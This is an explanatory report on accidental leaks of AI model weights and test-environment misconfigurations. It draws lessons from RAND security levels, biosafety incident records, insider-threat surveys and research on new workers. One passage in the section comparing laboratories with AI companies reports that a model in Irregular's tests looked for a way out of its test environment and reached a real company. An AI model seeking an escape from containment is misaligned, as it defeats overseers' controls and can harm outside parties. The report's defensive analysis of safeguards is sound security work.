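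### Why weights are harder to lose than code

Code is easier to expose by mistake than model weights, partly because it is much smaller. At 40 characters a line, the source code of Claude Code comes to about 20 megabytes, small enough to send by email. RAND noted in 2024 that some frontier models already took up a terabyte or more, about 50,000 times as much. An employee is unlikely to attach that much data to a message or leave it in a software package without noticing.

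Engineers also keep code on their laptops as part of ordinary work. Anthropic sends users a version of Claude Code with every release, so one extra file in the package is enough to cause a leak. A closed lab doesn't publish its weights as part of routine work, and it can keep them on a few servers.

Those few servers can also limit how much data leaves them. Under one arrangement RAND suggests, researchers may run any code on the weights but can take out only one gigabyte of results a month. The limit is meant to slow down thieves, but it would also stop an employee who starts copying the wrong folder. If the folder held a one-terabyte model, the transfer would end after a thousandth of it.

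Small and compressed models get much less protection from this. Developers compress a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, and RAND warns that versions with 4 bits per weight still perform decently. Simple arithmetic gives these sizes:

| Model | At 16 bits per weight | At 4 bits per weight | Time to send the 4-bit copy at 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest LLaMA (7 billion weights) | 14 GB | 3.5 GB | About 4 months |
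| Largest LLaMA (65 billion) | 130 GB | 33 GB | Almost 3 years |
| A model with 500 billion weights | 1,000 GB | 250 GB | About 21 years |

The smallest copy fits on a cheap USB stick and would hardly stand out in a company's network traffic. Even part of a large model may be dangerous, because some models consist of many specialised parts. RAND therefore advises companies to set their limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller. It concedes that this approach may stop working if much smaller models gain dangerous capabilities.

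The large size of model weights does not protect them if permissions are set wrongly. The Microsoft researchers exposed 38 terabytes, far more than a one-terabyte model, without moving any of it. They published a link, and anyone who found it could download the data. Leaked credentials have a similar effect, because anyone who holds them gets the employee's access. If xAI's key had opened the storage for its weights, only a limit on outgoing data or an alert monitoring team could have stopped a stranger from copying them all.

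### RAND's measures against honest error

RAND designed its security levels around attackers, but several of the measures also guard against mistakes by well-meaning staff. At level 2, a company keeps weights only on servers, never on laptops. It also either prevents staff from making unapproved copies or regularly searches its network for them. The searches are especially useful for finding copies that staff have forgotten. At level 3, the company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places and gives no outside service access to them.

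Level 3 also limits how many people can do what:

- up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights, with a limit on what they take out;
- up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network;
- up to 20 may make copies.

Some of the experts whom RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Such a limit reduces the number of insiders who might turn malicious. It probably helps less against honest mistakes, because the same copying still has to be done and each remaining person does more of it, though they also get more practice. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying their internals require full access to the weights, so researchers under a tight limit will be tempted to find a way around it. To avoid this, a company has to provide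 tools that work within the limit.

Review by a second person works best against slips, such as typing the wrong setting, because a colleague may well notice them. It is weaker against mistakes that come from a false belief, because the colleague can share that belief. RAND recommends that at least two people approve every change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve each full copy of the weights.

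It also works only if the system requires it. One Microsoft employee could create the faulty link alone, and a developer can publish a key without anyone's approval. RAND therefore recommends enforcing rules through software wherever possible instead of relying on people to follow them. It gives the example of millions of emails meant for the US military, whose addresses end in .mil, that people sent to Mali's .ml addresses by mistake. Reminders won't prevent every such error, but a mail program can block the wrong ending every time.

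## What biosafety records show about human error

AI companies have published too few incidents to show how often trained people make dangerous mistakes, and they rarely say how many employees had the chance to make one. Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes have better records. Their staff are trained, several barriers usually have to fail before a microbe escapes, and an escape could harm people far from the building. A technician may wear gloves and a mask and work at a biological safety cabinet, a ventilated enclosure that keeps airborne germs away from the user. The strictest laboratories, at biosafety level 4, handle viruses such as Ebola. Most serious germs that don't require level 4 are handled at level 3.

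Some countries also require laboratories to report lapses. Canadian facilities must report any exposure to a germ or toxin above the lowest risk group. In the United States, laboratories must immediately report the theft, loss or release of a "select agent", a germ or toxin that the government lists as a severe threat. By contrast, outsiders were the first to report most of the known leaks at AI companies.

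Even biosafety researchers sometimes borrow error rates from other fields. When the consultancy Gryphon Scientific assessed risky virus research for the US government in 2016, it found no complete study of human reliability in biological laboratories, so it used figures from transport, chemical plants and the nuclear industry. Klotz (2019), who describes the assessment in *Human error in high-biocontainment labs*, thought the mandatory incident reports already contained enough data.

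### From a count to a rate

*Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) reports 71 confirmed exposures that year, affecting 132 people. There were 1,052 active licences, so the rate was 67.5 exposures per 1,000 licences, or about one a year for every 15.

This rate can't be converted to a rate per person, because one licence may cover a handful of people or a large hospital laboratory, and Canada doesn't collect data on the size of the workforce. It also isn't a rate for high containment, because 93% of the licences are for risk group 2, which covers moderately dangerous germs such as *Salmonella*.

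Between 2016 and 2023, government public health laboratories averaged 165 exposures per 1,000 licences a year, while private companies averaged 11.5. Companies may be more careful, have fewer people per licence, do safer work or report fewer of their exposures. The data don't show which of these explain the difference.

Canada's rate of reported laboratory exposures has also risen. Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022*, counted 40 incidents, or 38 per 1,000 licences. The following year's report, by Nafees, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), counted 63, or 61.5 per 1,000. Tran and colleagues suggest that the rate rose because laboratories returned to normal work after the pandemic and became more familiar with the reporting process. An AI company that starts a reporting system should expect reports to rise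 in the first years as staff become familiar with it, and shouldn't take this as proof that they have become careless.

The United States publishes the number of people with authorised access, which is a better denominator. At the end of 2024, 8,902 people at 230 registered organisations had approval to handle select agents, according to the annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work. That year the programme received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of thefts. A release means that a worker was exposed or the material got past the primary barriers.

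Registered organisations reported 83 of the 273 releases, which is 9.3 per 1,000 approved people, or one a year for every 107. The other 190 happened at unregistered laboratories, whose staff are not among the 8,902 approved people, so dividing all 273 releases by 8,902 would give an inflated rate of 31 per 1,000. The programme judged that 42 releases carried minimal or no risk of exposure, and its other figures imply that all of these came from registered organisations. That leaves 41 releases at registered organisations with a real exposure, or one for every 217 approved people.

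These are probably the most useful figures in the biosafety records for estimating lapses at an AI company, because they relate lapses to the number of people with access. They are still rough, since some approved people seldom enter the laboratory and the figures include only lapses that somebody noticed and reported. They also cover staff at all levels, not just junior staff.

The laboratory found the material again in one of the nine losses, and the programme put the other eight down to record-keeping, such as staff using or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. Two further reports involved the reverse problem, with select agents found outside registered space or not listed in the inventory. An AI company has the same problems when a researcher deletes a copy of the weights without recording the deletion, or keeps a copy that the security team doesn't know about.

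### How much of it is human error

Estimates of the share of incidents due to human error mostly fall between 60% and 80%, but they count different things.

Klotz attributed 594 of the 749 incidents in American select agent reports for 2009 to 2015 to human error. He attributed 86 of 128 to it in reports to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) for 2004 to 2017, which cover only germs containing recombinant DNA. He defined human error broadly. The select agent programme sorted incidents into seven categories, and he treated all of them except equipment failure as involving human error, so bites from infected animals counted. Klotz was arguing for tighter limits on research with dangerous flu viruses, and a high share of human error supports his case that good building design can't prevent escapes.

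*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023), a review of published reports, found a similar share among infections. It attributed 69.3% of 309 infections, eight of them fatal, to procedural errors. However, a single type of *Salmonella* caused 154 of the infections, and 150 of those were attributed to procedural errors. Many came from one outbreak among students and laboratory employees across 38 US states. Without those 154 cases, the share falls to about 41%. It returns to about 70% if needlestick injuries and spills, which the review listed separately, also count as human error.

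| Records | Share | What counts as human error |
|---|---|---|
| Klotz, select agent reports | 79% of incidents | Everything except equipment failure |
| Klotz, NIH reports | 67% of incidents | Klotz's reading of detailed reports |
| Blacksell and colleagues | 69% of infections | Procedural errors, including poor training |
| Tran and colleagues, Canada 2024 | 62% of exposures | Errors and violations, often alongside other causes |

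The Canadian figure is the most informative because facilities can name several causes for one incident, and they named 2.35 on average. Besides human factors, they cited problems with written procedures in 38% of exposures, equipment in 34%, training in 32%, supervision in 28% and communication in 25%. Many errors therefore happened where management or procedures were already flawed, as Reason's account of latent faults would predict. However, the category of human factors combines slips, mistakes and violations, so the data can't show how often people knowingly broke rules.

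Chatham House's *The hidden scale of laboratory accidents* (2023) described nearly 70% of known causes as "avoidable human error". It was apparently summarising the review by Blacksell and colleagues, whose 69.3% is a share of all infections, including those without a known cause. Whether the errors were avoidable is a separate question. Klotz describes a researcher who closed a centrifuge lid on a misplaced wrench, which jumped and knocked a plate of germs onto the counter. A rule that prevented this would probably also have prevented much ordinary work.

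All these shares depend on somebody knowing what happened. The NIH reports included 11 infections, and investigators confirmed human error in only three. In the other eight, neither the infected workers nor their managers knew how the infection had occurred. *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) extended the review by Blacksell and colleagues to 712 infections up to 2024, and concluded that most causes are unknown or under-reported. People are more likely to notice a dropped flask than a badly fitted mask, so the recorded errors are probably the more visible ones.

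A high share of incidents caused by human error also doesn't mean that errors are frequent. Laboratories that average one incident every ten years and laboratories that average one a week could both attribute 70% of their incidents to human error. Anyone estimating how often breaches happen needs incident rates per person or per licence.

### Why the experience figures can't show who is riskier

Canada also records the role, education and laboratory experience of the people exposed. Tran, Abalos and colleagues (2026), in *Affected Persons in Laboratory Exposures to Human Pathogens and Toxins in Canada*, analysed nine years of these records, from 2016 to 2024:

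| Role | People exposed | Share of those exposed | People infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technicians and technologists | 788 | 74.5% | 21 |
| Students | 113 | 10.7% | 8 |
| Researchers | 33 | 3.1% | 2 |
| Supervisors and managers | 20 | 1.9% | 1 |
| Animal handlers | 12 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Other or unknown | 92 | 8.7% | 4 |

Half of the people had at least 7.5 years of laboratory experience. More than half held a technical or trades diploma as their highest qualification, and this group had the most experience, with a median of 10 years. In 2024 alone, median experience was 8.5 years for technicians and zero for students.

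Experienced technicians may account for more exposures than students simply because there are far more of them and they spend far more hours with live cultures. Students had 10.7% of exposures. If they make up 5% of everyone who works in these laboratories, a student is more than twice as likely to be exposed as anyone else, but if they make up 20%, a student is less than half as likely. Nobody knows the actual percentage, because facilities don't have to report how many people they employ in each role. Tran and colleagues therefore warn against reading the shares of exposures as a measure of risk.

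Even if the table gave the size of each group, it would describe the people who were exposed, who aren't always the people who made the error. Each incident exposed about two people on average, and most of those people had inhaled something. If a student opens the wrong plate on an open bench, the records may list the student and three experienced technicians who were standing nearby.

The table allows one comparison with a known denominator, the share of exposed people who became infected. This was 7% for the 113 students and under 3% for the technicians. Infected people also had less experience, with a median of 4.5 years against 8 for the rest. This could mean that newcomers protect themselves less well or react more slowly. But only 36 people became infected, the difference between roles was not statistically significant, and students often work with different germs. Students may also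 report small exposures only if they fall ill, which would raise the share of their recorded exposures that end in infection.

By contrast, an earlier Canadian study, *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022), described nine incidents that led to infections and found that most of the people affected were highly educated and had years of experience. Nine cases can't establish how experience affects risk either. The biosafety records are good evidence about human error in general but provide almost none about junior staff, so evidence on tenure has to come from other kinds of work.

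### Dangerous material that people believed was safe

Many exposures happen because people don't know what they are handling. In the United States, 945 people received medical checks or treatment after releases in 2024, and 876 of them were connected with unregistered laboratories. Unregistered laboratories include hospital and diagnostic laboratories, where a technician may examine a patient's sample on an open bench and only later discover that it contains a select agent.

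Canadian reports describe the same situation. Risk group 3, which covers more dangerous germs, accounted for 7% of licences but 36% of the germs involved in exposures in 2024. Some of these exposures happened when staff worked on an open bench without knowing that a culture contained a higher-risk germ. This is a mistake in Reason's sense, because the steps would be fine for the sample the technician thinks they have.

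Mistakes in research laboratories often involve germs that someone was supposed to have killed. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022) describes how researchers in Oakland, California, injected 50 mice with supposedly dead anthrax in 2004. When 49 of the mice quickly died, the researchers realised that the anthrax was alive and that they had been exposed. According to a government audit that Klotz quotes, a US Defense Department laboratory sent live anthrax to almost 200 laboratories over 12 years, believing it was dead. The recipients relied on the sender's work, so the sender's error made their own precautions ineffective too.

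The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, had several such lapses in 2014. In June, staff at one of its high-containment laboratories in Atlanta treated anthrax with a method that didn't reliably kill the spores. They checked for growth for only 24 hours, saw none, and passed the material to colleagues in less protected laboratories. They discovered the error about a week later, when bacteria had grown on plates left in an incubator. Dozens of employees may have been exposed. Blacksell and colleagues classify the cause as a procedural error and list no infections.

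A second lapse had begun in January, when a CDC influenza laboratory contaminated a sample of a fairly mild bird flu virus with the far deadlier H5N1. It later sent the sample to a government poultry laboratory in Georgia, where the chickens fell ill and died. The poultry laboratory found H5N1 and told the CDC influenza team in May, but the agency's leadership didn't hear about it until July, about six weeks later. Blacksell and colleagues list this as another procedural error, again without human infections.

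The contamination was an error at the bench, but the six-week delay occurred because people who knew about the problem didn't tell those who could stop the work and check for other contaminated samples. By the time the leadership heard about it, the anthrax lapse had been in the news for weeks. Similarly, Anthropic found its own incidents in 2026 by searching its records, which it did only after OpenAI had disclosed an attack.

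Also in 2014, CDC scientists mixed up samples and sent live Ebola virus out of a level 4 laboratory instead of dead virus, Klotz reports. Nobody caught the disease. That July, old vials of smallpox virus turned up in cold storage during a laboratory move on the National Institutes of Health campus. Blacksell and colleagues cite the discovery as evidence of weaknesses in keeping inventories and passing on institutional knowledge. The vials are a good example of a latent fault because they had not yet done any harm.

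### How much goes unreported

The best evidence on under-reporting comes from an anonymous survey in Belgium covering 2007 to 2012, which Manheim and Lewis describe. Only three laboratory infections in the country had become public, but respondents described another 74 to 95, of which 19 to 26 involved more dangerous germs such as those that cause tuberculosis and rabies. The public had heard of roughly one in thirty. Staff may have reported a much larger share to their employers, but anyone who counts only public cases, as outsiders have to do with AI companies, could badly underestimate the total.

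Manheim and Lewis compiled their list by searching news stories, books, government documents and academic papers, though not systematically. They found 71 events between 1975 and 2016, including a few deliberate attacks. A 2019 review of medical papers had found only three of the 71. Many of the others are known only because a campaign group, the Sunshine Project, requested records from US universities for 2003 to 2006. Manheim and Lewis call their list a "generously underestimated lower bound". It is useful for seeing how accidents happen, but too incomplete for calculating how often they do.

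Legal duties to report incidents help, though probably less for near misses. Canada's reporting system for laboratory incidents received 928 reports from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures and 355 confirmed incidents without an exposure (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024, *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*). In most kinds of work, harmless lapses greatly outnumber harmful ones, so the nearly even split suggests that most near misses never reach the regulator. Perhaps the law doesn't cover them, or staff see no point in reporting them.

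Confidential hotlines have added very little. Two US government departments let anyone report concerns about select agents in confidence. Together they received one report in 2024 and no more than five in any year since 2015, while laboratories filed 282 required reports of losses and releases in 2024 alone. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the hotlines are meant more for complaints than for routine accidents, but an AI company shouldn't expect a hotline alone to reveal ordinary lapses.

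Canadian laboratories took a median of five days to report an exposure in 2024. That figure covers only incidents that somebody eventually recognised. People also stay quiet because they fear blame, and Manheim and Lewis add that a laboratory may lose funding if it reports an accident.

### What carries over to AI companies

The kinds of error found in biosafety records are similar to those at AI companies. Trained people in every field drop things, forget steps and fail to update inventories, and engineers make similar slips with permissions and file copies. The similarity is even closer for false beliefs about safety. The Irregular engineers ran tests on a connected network, apparently believing that it was sealed, much as scientists handled live anthrax that they thought was dead. In both cases, an independent check of the network or the material would have been more useful than a reminder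 to be careful.

The rate per person is less certain, but it is a starting point for estimates. Biosafety, a mature field with vetted staff, inspections and a legal duty to report, has roughly one reported release a year for every 100 to 200 people with access. AI companies change their tools and test environments much faster than laboratories change their procedures, which probably leads to more errors. However, AI companies can program their systems to reject public folders and open connections, a safeguard that laboratories don't have against errors such as a slipped needle.

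The harm done by biosafety accidents is a poor guide to the harm a security breach could do at an AI company. None of the 273 US releases in 2024 made anyone ill, and in Canada only 3.4% of the people exposed over nine years became infected. Early treatment probably helped, since 29% of those exposed received preventive drugs within a week. An AI company can cancel a published key just as quickly, but it has no similar remedy for leaked weights. Between 2004 and 2005, a company accidentally sent a dangerous flu strain to more than 6,000 laboratories in test kits, and nobody became infected. If an AI company sent its weights to 6,000 recipients, at least one of them would very probably keep a copy.

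Illness can also reveal a laboratory error after the fact. A worker who missed the original error may develop a fever, and routine blood tests sometimes reveal infections that nobody had noticed. The theft of model weights produces no comparable sign, because the company's own copy still works as before. However, computers can keep a record of everything that happened. Anthropic could search hundreds of millions of old transcripts for signs of internet access, whereas a laboratory can't replay what a technician did at the bench months earlier. Logs help only if the company keeps them and someone searches them.

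The biggest difference is that an AI model can look for a way out, whereas a germ that escapes through a torn glove does so by accident. In the Irregular tests, Claude Opus 4.7 looked for a way out and found a real company. The likelihood that an open connection leads to harm therefore depends on the model and its task, and may change with each new release. Decades of laboratory records can't show how often a capable model will exploit a lapse that an earlier one ignored.

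A faulty setting can also affect far more than a spill does. A spill usually exposes a few people once, while the open connection at Irregular lasted about half a year and affected tests for several companies. Anyone basing an estimate on biosafety records should therefore use the laboratory rates only for how often people make errors, and work out separately how long each error lasts and how many runs or files it exposes.

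## Whether junior staff cause more breaches than experienced staff

Nobody has published data showing whether junior staff cause more breaches at AI companies than experienced staff do. They might, since newcomers make more errors in many kinds of work. The closest evidence comes from studies of insider incidents, which cover staff at every level, and from research on injuries, hospital deaths and phishing, some of which compares newer and more experienced people.

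### What insider-threat studies measure

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) attributes 8% of breaches to staff errors. The most common errors were sending data to the wrong person, leaving an online data store open, and losing something. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) attributes 53% of insider incidents to careless or negligent employees.

| | Verizon | Ponemon Institute |
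|---|---|---|
| Cases | Over 22,000 breaches in 145 countries | 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations |
| Where the data come from | Verizon's own investigations, public cases and almost 100 contributors, such as police forces and insurers | Interviews with 8,750 IT and security staff |
| What counts as a case | Confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised | Damage to core data, networks or systems by an insider, or by an outsider using an employee's stolen login |
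| Who paid for it | Verizon, a US telecommunications company that also investigates breaches | DTEX, a security vendor |
| Share put down to error | 8% | 53% |

The shares differ mainly because the studies divide by different totals. Verizon counts all breaches, 88% of which involved outsiders, while Ponemon Institute leaves out most attacks by outsiders. The two studies nearly agree when their totals cover similar cases. Verizon counts 1,750 breaches caused by error and 766 in which insiders misused their access, so errors make up 70% of the combined total. Negligence accounts for 66% of Ponemon Institute's cases when stolen logins are excluded.

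The definitions still differ. DTEX's *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year* describes the main group as "negligent or mistaken employees", and Ponemon Institute's examples include people who ignore security policies. Verizon counts knowing violations as misuse even when the person meant no harm, such as when an employee emails company data to a personal account to work from home. Convenience was a motive in 60% of Verizon's misuse breaches, and adding those breaches to the errors would raise the share to nearly nine in ten.

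Two other figures are easy to misread. Verizon found a "human element" in 62% of breaches, but this includes cases where criminals tricked someone. In the 2025 edition, errors accounted for 14% of breaches and tricks such as phishing for 23%, according to a chart reproduced by DomainTools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cost of Insider Incidents Surges 20% to Nearly $20m* gives Ponemon Institute's 53% for negligence as a share of costs. Negligence accounted for 53% of both incidents and costs, or $10.3 million of the average organisation's $19.5 million.

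None of these percentages is the probability that an employee will cause a breach. Verizon's share for errors fell from 25% in the 2024 edition to 12% and then 8%. Verizon had begun collecting far more data on ransomware and extortion, which made errors a smaller part of the total, so the drop doesn't mean that staff became more careful. Verizon also writes that errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before, presumably meaning that the number of such breaches rose.

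Ponemon Institute reports an average of 13.8 negligent incidents a year per organisation, but the organisations it studied ranged from fewer than 500 employees to more than 75,000. That average would mean one incident a year for every 36 employees at a company of 500, and one for every 5,400 at a company of 75,000. The average is also too high for organisations in general, because the study covered only those that had had at least one serious insider incident.

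Neither study shows whether junior staff are more likely to make mistakes. Verizon sorts the people responsible by job, such as developer or system administrator, so an intern and a developer with twenty years of experience could fall into the same category. The Ponemon Institute sorts incidents by motive.

### Injuries in the first month of a job

Better evidence on inexperience comes from Ontario, where Curtis Breslin and Peter Smith of the Institute for Work & Health studied workers' compensation claims. In a 2006 paper, they found that people in their first month in a job claimed for injuries that kept them off work at four times the rate of people who had held their job for more than a year. According to the institute's *“Newness” and the risk of occupational injury*, they took the claims from 2000 and used a labour survey to estimate how many people had been in their jobs for each length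 of time. This gave them a rate per worker, which the insider-threat studies lack.

Breslin and Smith also adjusted for age, gender, sector and whether the work was manual, so the difference isn't simply due to new workers being young. Their 2013 update covered ten years and found three times the risk in the first month, according to the Institute for Work & Health's *Ontario prevention system shifts risk-of-injury emphasis from “young workers” to “new workers”*.

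The Institute for Work & Health's *Review confirms prevention system’s message about injury risks and new workers* describes a later review that found six reasonably good studies of sudden injuries among people with less than a year in a job or company. Four found a significantly higher risk, but two did not. Breslin still considers the threefold figure sound.

However, injury rates don't measure how often workers make mistakes. A new worker may get hurt because a colleague left a machine unguarded. New workers may also get more dangerous tasks. Adjusting for manual work can't rule this out, because a new roofer on the ladder and a foreman on the ground may both count as manual workers.

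Time in a job can also be a poor measure of experience. Bena, Giraudo and colleagues (2013) point out in *Job tenure and work injuries* that people on short contracts may return to the same company to do the same work. A contractor at an AI company could be in the first month of a fourth contract and know the test environments better than most permanent staff.

### Deaths when new doctors start

Hospitals allow a different kind of comparison because new doctors start at a set time each year, in July in the United States and in August in Britain. Researchers can compare similar patients at the same hospital before and after the new doctors arrive. This partly avoids the problem of newcomers getting different tasks from experienced staff.

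*A systematic review of the effects of residency training on patient outcomes* found 19 studies comparing the start of the training year with other months. Fourteen of them, mostly on surgery, found no difference in patient outcomes. Of the other five, one found that mortality was higher in July and fell over the year, and another found more preventable complications but no increase in deaths.

*Insights into temporal patterns of hospital patient safety* reports that a 2011 review by Young and colleagues concluded that deaths generally rise and hospitals become less efficient at the changeover, although the studies varied a great deal. Sample size may explain part of the disagreement between studies. *Early In-Hospital Mortality following Trainee Doctors' First Day at Work* notes that most of the studies without a significant effect covered only one or a few hospitals, too few to detect a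 small difference. A study of many American hospitals from 1993 to 2001 did find a small relative rise in mortality at teaching hospitals.

Some kinds of care may be riskier around the changeover. *Assessing the impact of a shadowing programme on in-hospital mortality* cites a study of heart surgery in which the odds of dying after a complex operation were 30% higher during that period. It also cites earlier English research that found no significant change in deaths.

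Overall, the effect on patients is probably small, but new doctors could still make many more errors than experienced ones. A senior doctor, a nurse or a pharmacist may catch a wrong dose before the patient receives it, so the number of deaths depends on both how many errors doctors make and how many are caught. If new doctors do make many more errors, the hospital results are encouraging for AI companies, because they suggest that good supervision can prevent most of the harm.

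The changeover also breaks up whole teams. If more patients die in August, the cause could be new doctors' lack of skill or that nobody on the ward has worked together before. An AI company that reorganises its evaluation team may face the second problem even if everyone on it is experienced.

### Who falls for phishing emails

Phishing tests are closer to information security, and employers can record who receives each email and who clicks. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) sent more than 13,000 simulated phishing emails to about 1,300 employees of 20 European companies with a common owner. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks. Even if they made up 10%, new employees were about three times as likely as other employees to fall for an email.

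This is close to the Ontario figure, but the evidence is weaker. Tóth and colleagues give the shares only in round numbers and don't adjust for new employees' jobs. Part of the difference may also come from new employees never having seen a test email at that company. Employees overall fell for about 5% of the emails over the whole year, which would put new employees at roughly 13%, but the entire workforce fell for 8.5% in January, before anyone had received the follow-up training.

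The new employees had, however, completed an online security course, and had to answer at least eight of ten questions correctly before they could use internal systems. The course evidently didn't bring them up to the level of their colleagues.

Age is a poor proxy for time in the job. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company, found that susceptibility to phishing was linked to age and computer skills. It also cites earlier research that found both younger and older people more at risk. According to a summary in *A Serious Game for Simulating Cyberattacks to Teach Cybersecurity* (2023), the most vulnerable employees used computers every day for repetitive tasks with specialised software. This is a difference between jobs rather than ranks, and few engineers at AI companies do that kind of work.

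Falling for phishing is also a different error from setting the wrong permission on a folder. The phishing results are therefore direct evidence about stolen logins, but only indirect evidence about lapses in model isolation or accidental leaks of weights.

### New people do different work

New and experienced staff are hard to compare mainly because they do different work. If an AI company asks new engineers to set up test environments while experienced engineers write research plans, the new engineers will make nearly all the configuration errors, even if they are just as careful and skilled.

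Verizon's data show how strongly the task affects who makes the errors. In the 2024 edition, ordinary users made 87% of the errors, up from 20% a year earlier, while the share for system administrators fell from 46% to 11%. Verizon's *Miscellaneous Errors* attributes this largely to a rise in data sent to the wrong recipient. Anybody can send an email to the wrong address, but usually only an administrator can misconfigure a server, so the fall in administrators' share doesn't mean they became more careful.

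New employees can also look safer than they are because they do different tasks. A company might bar them from accessing model weights for their first six months. They will then cause no leaks of weights in that time, but this shows only that the restriction works. A fair comparison would take one operation, such as opening a firewall or sharing a folder, and count errors per thousand operations for new and experienced employees.

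### Why senior staff may cause more harm

Experienced employees can often do more damage with a single error. In Verizon's data, developers, system administrators and ordinary users cause error breaches most often. Ordinary users far outnumber the other two groups at most organisations, but developers and administrators tend to have access to more data and more powerful accounts.

Access also tends to build up over time. An engineer who needs a set of files for one project may still be able to open them three projects later, because nobody has a reason to remove the permission. Organisations are slow to correct such problems. Verizon found that they took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions in cloud services run by outside suppliers.

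Senior people also decide how systems work. If an architect makes new folders public by default, as uploads to Anthropic's website were, the records will show dozens of errors by ordinary staff and none by the architect. A manager who approves an exception to a network rule removes a safeguard for everyone who later uses that network. Anthropic's reliance on a single layer of defence in its evaluations was a similar decision.

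Long experience can lead people to take shortcuts, while a newcomer may still follow the written procedure. Colleagues may also review a new engineer's first changes closely but approve changes from the system's designer with little scrutiny.

This argument is convincing about the size of errors but less so about their number. Nobody has shown that experienced staff at AI companies make as many errors as junior staff, let alone more, and the Canadian laboratory records are not enough to settle the question. Access and seniority also don't always go together. A newly hired system administrator may get wide access on the first day, and so be able to do serious damage while still unfamiliar with the company. A company that is growing quickly may have many such people.

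### An example with numbers

Suppose a company has 40 junior and 60 senior employees. Juniors make errors three times as often, but seniors can reach five times as many files. For simplicity, assume each error exposes every file the person can reach. The threefold error ratio is roughly what the Ontario injury data and the European phishing tests show, and engineers who estimate human error also use a multiplier for inexperience. The other numbers are invented.

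| | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 40 | 60 |
| Errors per person per year | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Errors per year | 12 | 6 |
| Files exposed by each error | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Files exposed per year | 12,000 | 30,000 |

Juniors cause two-thirds of the breaches, but seniors expose 71% of the files. The average junior exposes 300 files a year and the average senior 500. Juniors would expose more files in total only if they outnumbered seniors by more than five to three.

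Supervision can change which group causes more breaches. For example, juniors might make 12 errors a year and seniors six. If colleagues review all the juniors' work and catch two-thirds of their errors, but nobody reviews the seniors' work, juniors cause four breaches and seniors six. Seniors would then look more careless in the company's records, although juniors make twice as many errors.

For model weights, the number of files matters much less, because one complete copy may be enough to cause the harm. If all 100 employees can copy the weights and are equally likely to do so in their work, the seniors' wider access to other files is irrelevant, and juniors would cause 12 of the 18 leaks. If only seniors can copy the weights, juniors can't leak them directly. A company therefore needs to know who can copy its weights or change the network rules for its test environments, and how often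 they do so. A general measure of each employee's access won't show this.

### How little standard training changed behaviour

If inexperience is the problem, training is an obvious remedy. The best test of standard security training took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed how 19,789 employees responded to simulated phishing emails over eight months.

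The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950 people each. When people in the control group clicked on a link in a simulated phishing email, they saw an ordinary error page. People in the other four groups saw training material instead. Depending on the group, this was a page to read or an interactive exercise, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email that had just fooled them.

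Training lowered the average failure rate by only 1.7 percentage points. The email's wording mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but almost 31% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, so the risk was not confined to a small group of careless or new employees.

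Few employees paid much attention to the training. More than half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees formally completed only 24%. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who saw one but didn't complete it, though Ho and colleagues caution that this may be because more conscientious people were more likely to finish. Each additional page of advice completed was associated with a higher risk of failing, possibly because only people who clicked repeatedly saw several pages.

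The hospital also required a yearly general security course. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year earlier. This comparison would miss a benefit that lasted for years, since every employee had to take the course. But in earlier studies that Ho and colleagues cite, people's scores on security quizzes fell back to their old level within months, so a lasting benefit seems unlikely.

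Tóth and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, after finding that the share of successful phishing emails fell from 8.5% to about 4% within the year. Employees who failed a test had to complete a short course before going back to work, which may have made them take it more seriously. However, the study had no untrained control group, and the companies used different emails over the year. At the hospital, some emails fooled over fifteen times as many people as others, so a switch to less convincing emails could produce the same improvement even if nobody learned anything. The hospital trial is better evidence on whether training works, although it doesn't rule out that compulsory follow-up courses work better.

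### What this means for new employees at AI companies

An AI company shouldn't treat a completed security course as a safeguard against breaches. Passing the quiz shows that a new evaluator knew the answers that day, but it gives little assurance that they will notice an open route to the internet three months later, with a deadline approaching.

The trial doesn't show that all teaching is useless. Spotting a deceptive email among hundreds of real ones depends heavily on attention, while setting up an isolated test environment depends more on knowing which networks are closed. Practice on the company's own systems should help more with that setup than general advice would, though the trial didn't test this.

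Supervised work is probably the better model. In 2012, after an English study found that patients admitted on new doctors' first day had a higher risk of early death, the National Health Service introduced a programme in which new doctors shadow others before they start. *Active learning and sector-specific simulations mitigate the first-month injury risk* describes Canadian research on apprentices, who often bypassed safety rules to keep up with production unless experienced co-workers showed them how to do the job safely and on time. This works only if the experienced person follows the rules, because a new engineer who shadows someone with bad habits will learn them.

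For an AI company, this suggests:

- giving new employees access to weights and network settings only when a task requires it, whatever their rank;
- having someone who knows the system work alongside them the first time they copy weights or set up a test environment;
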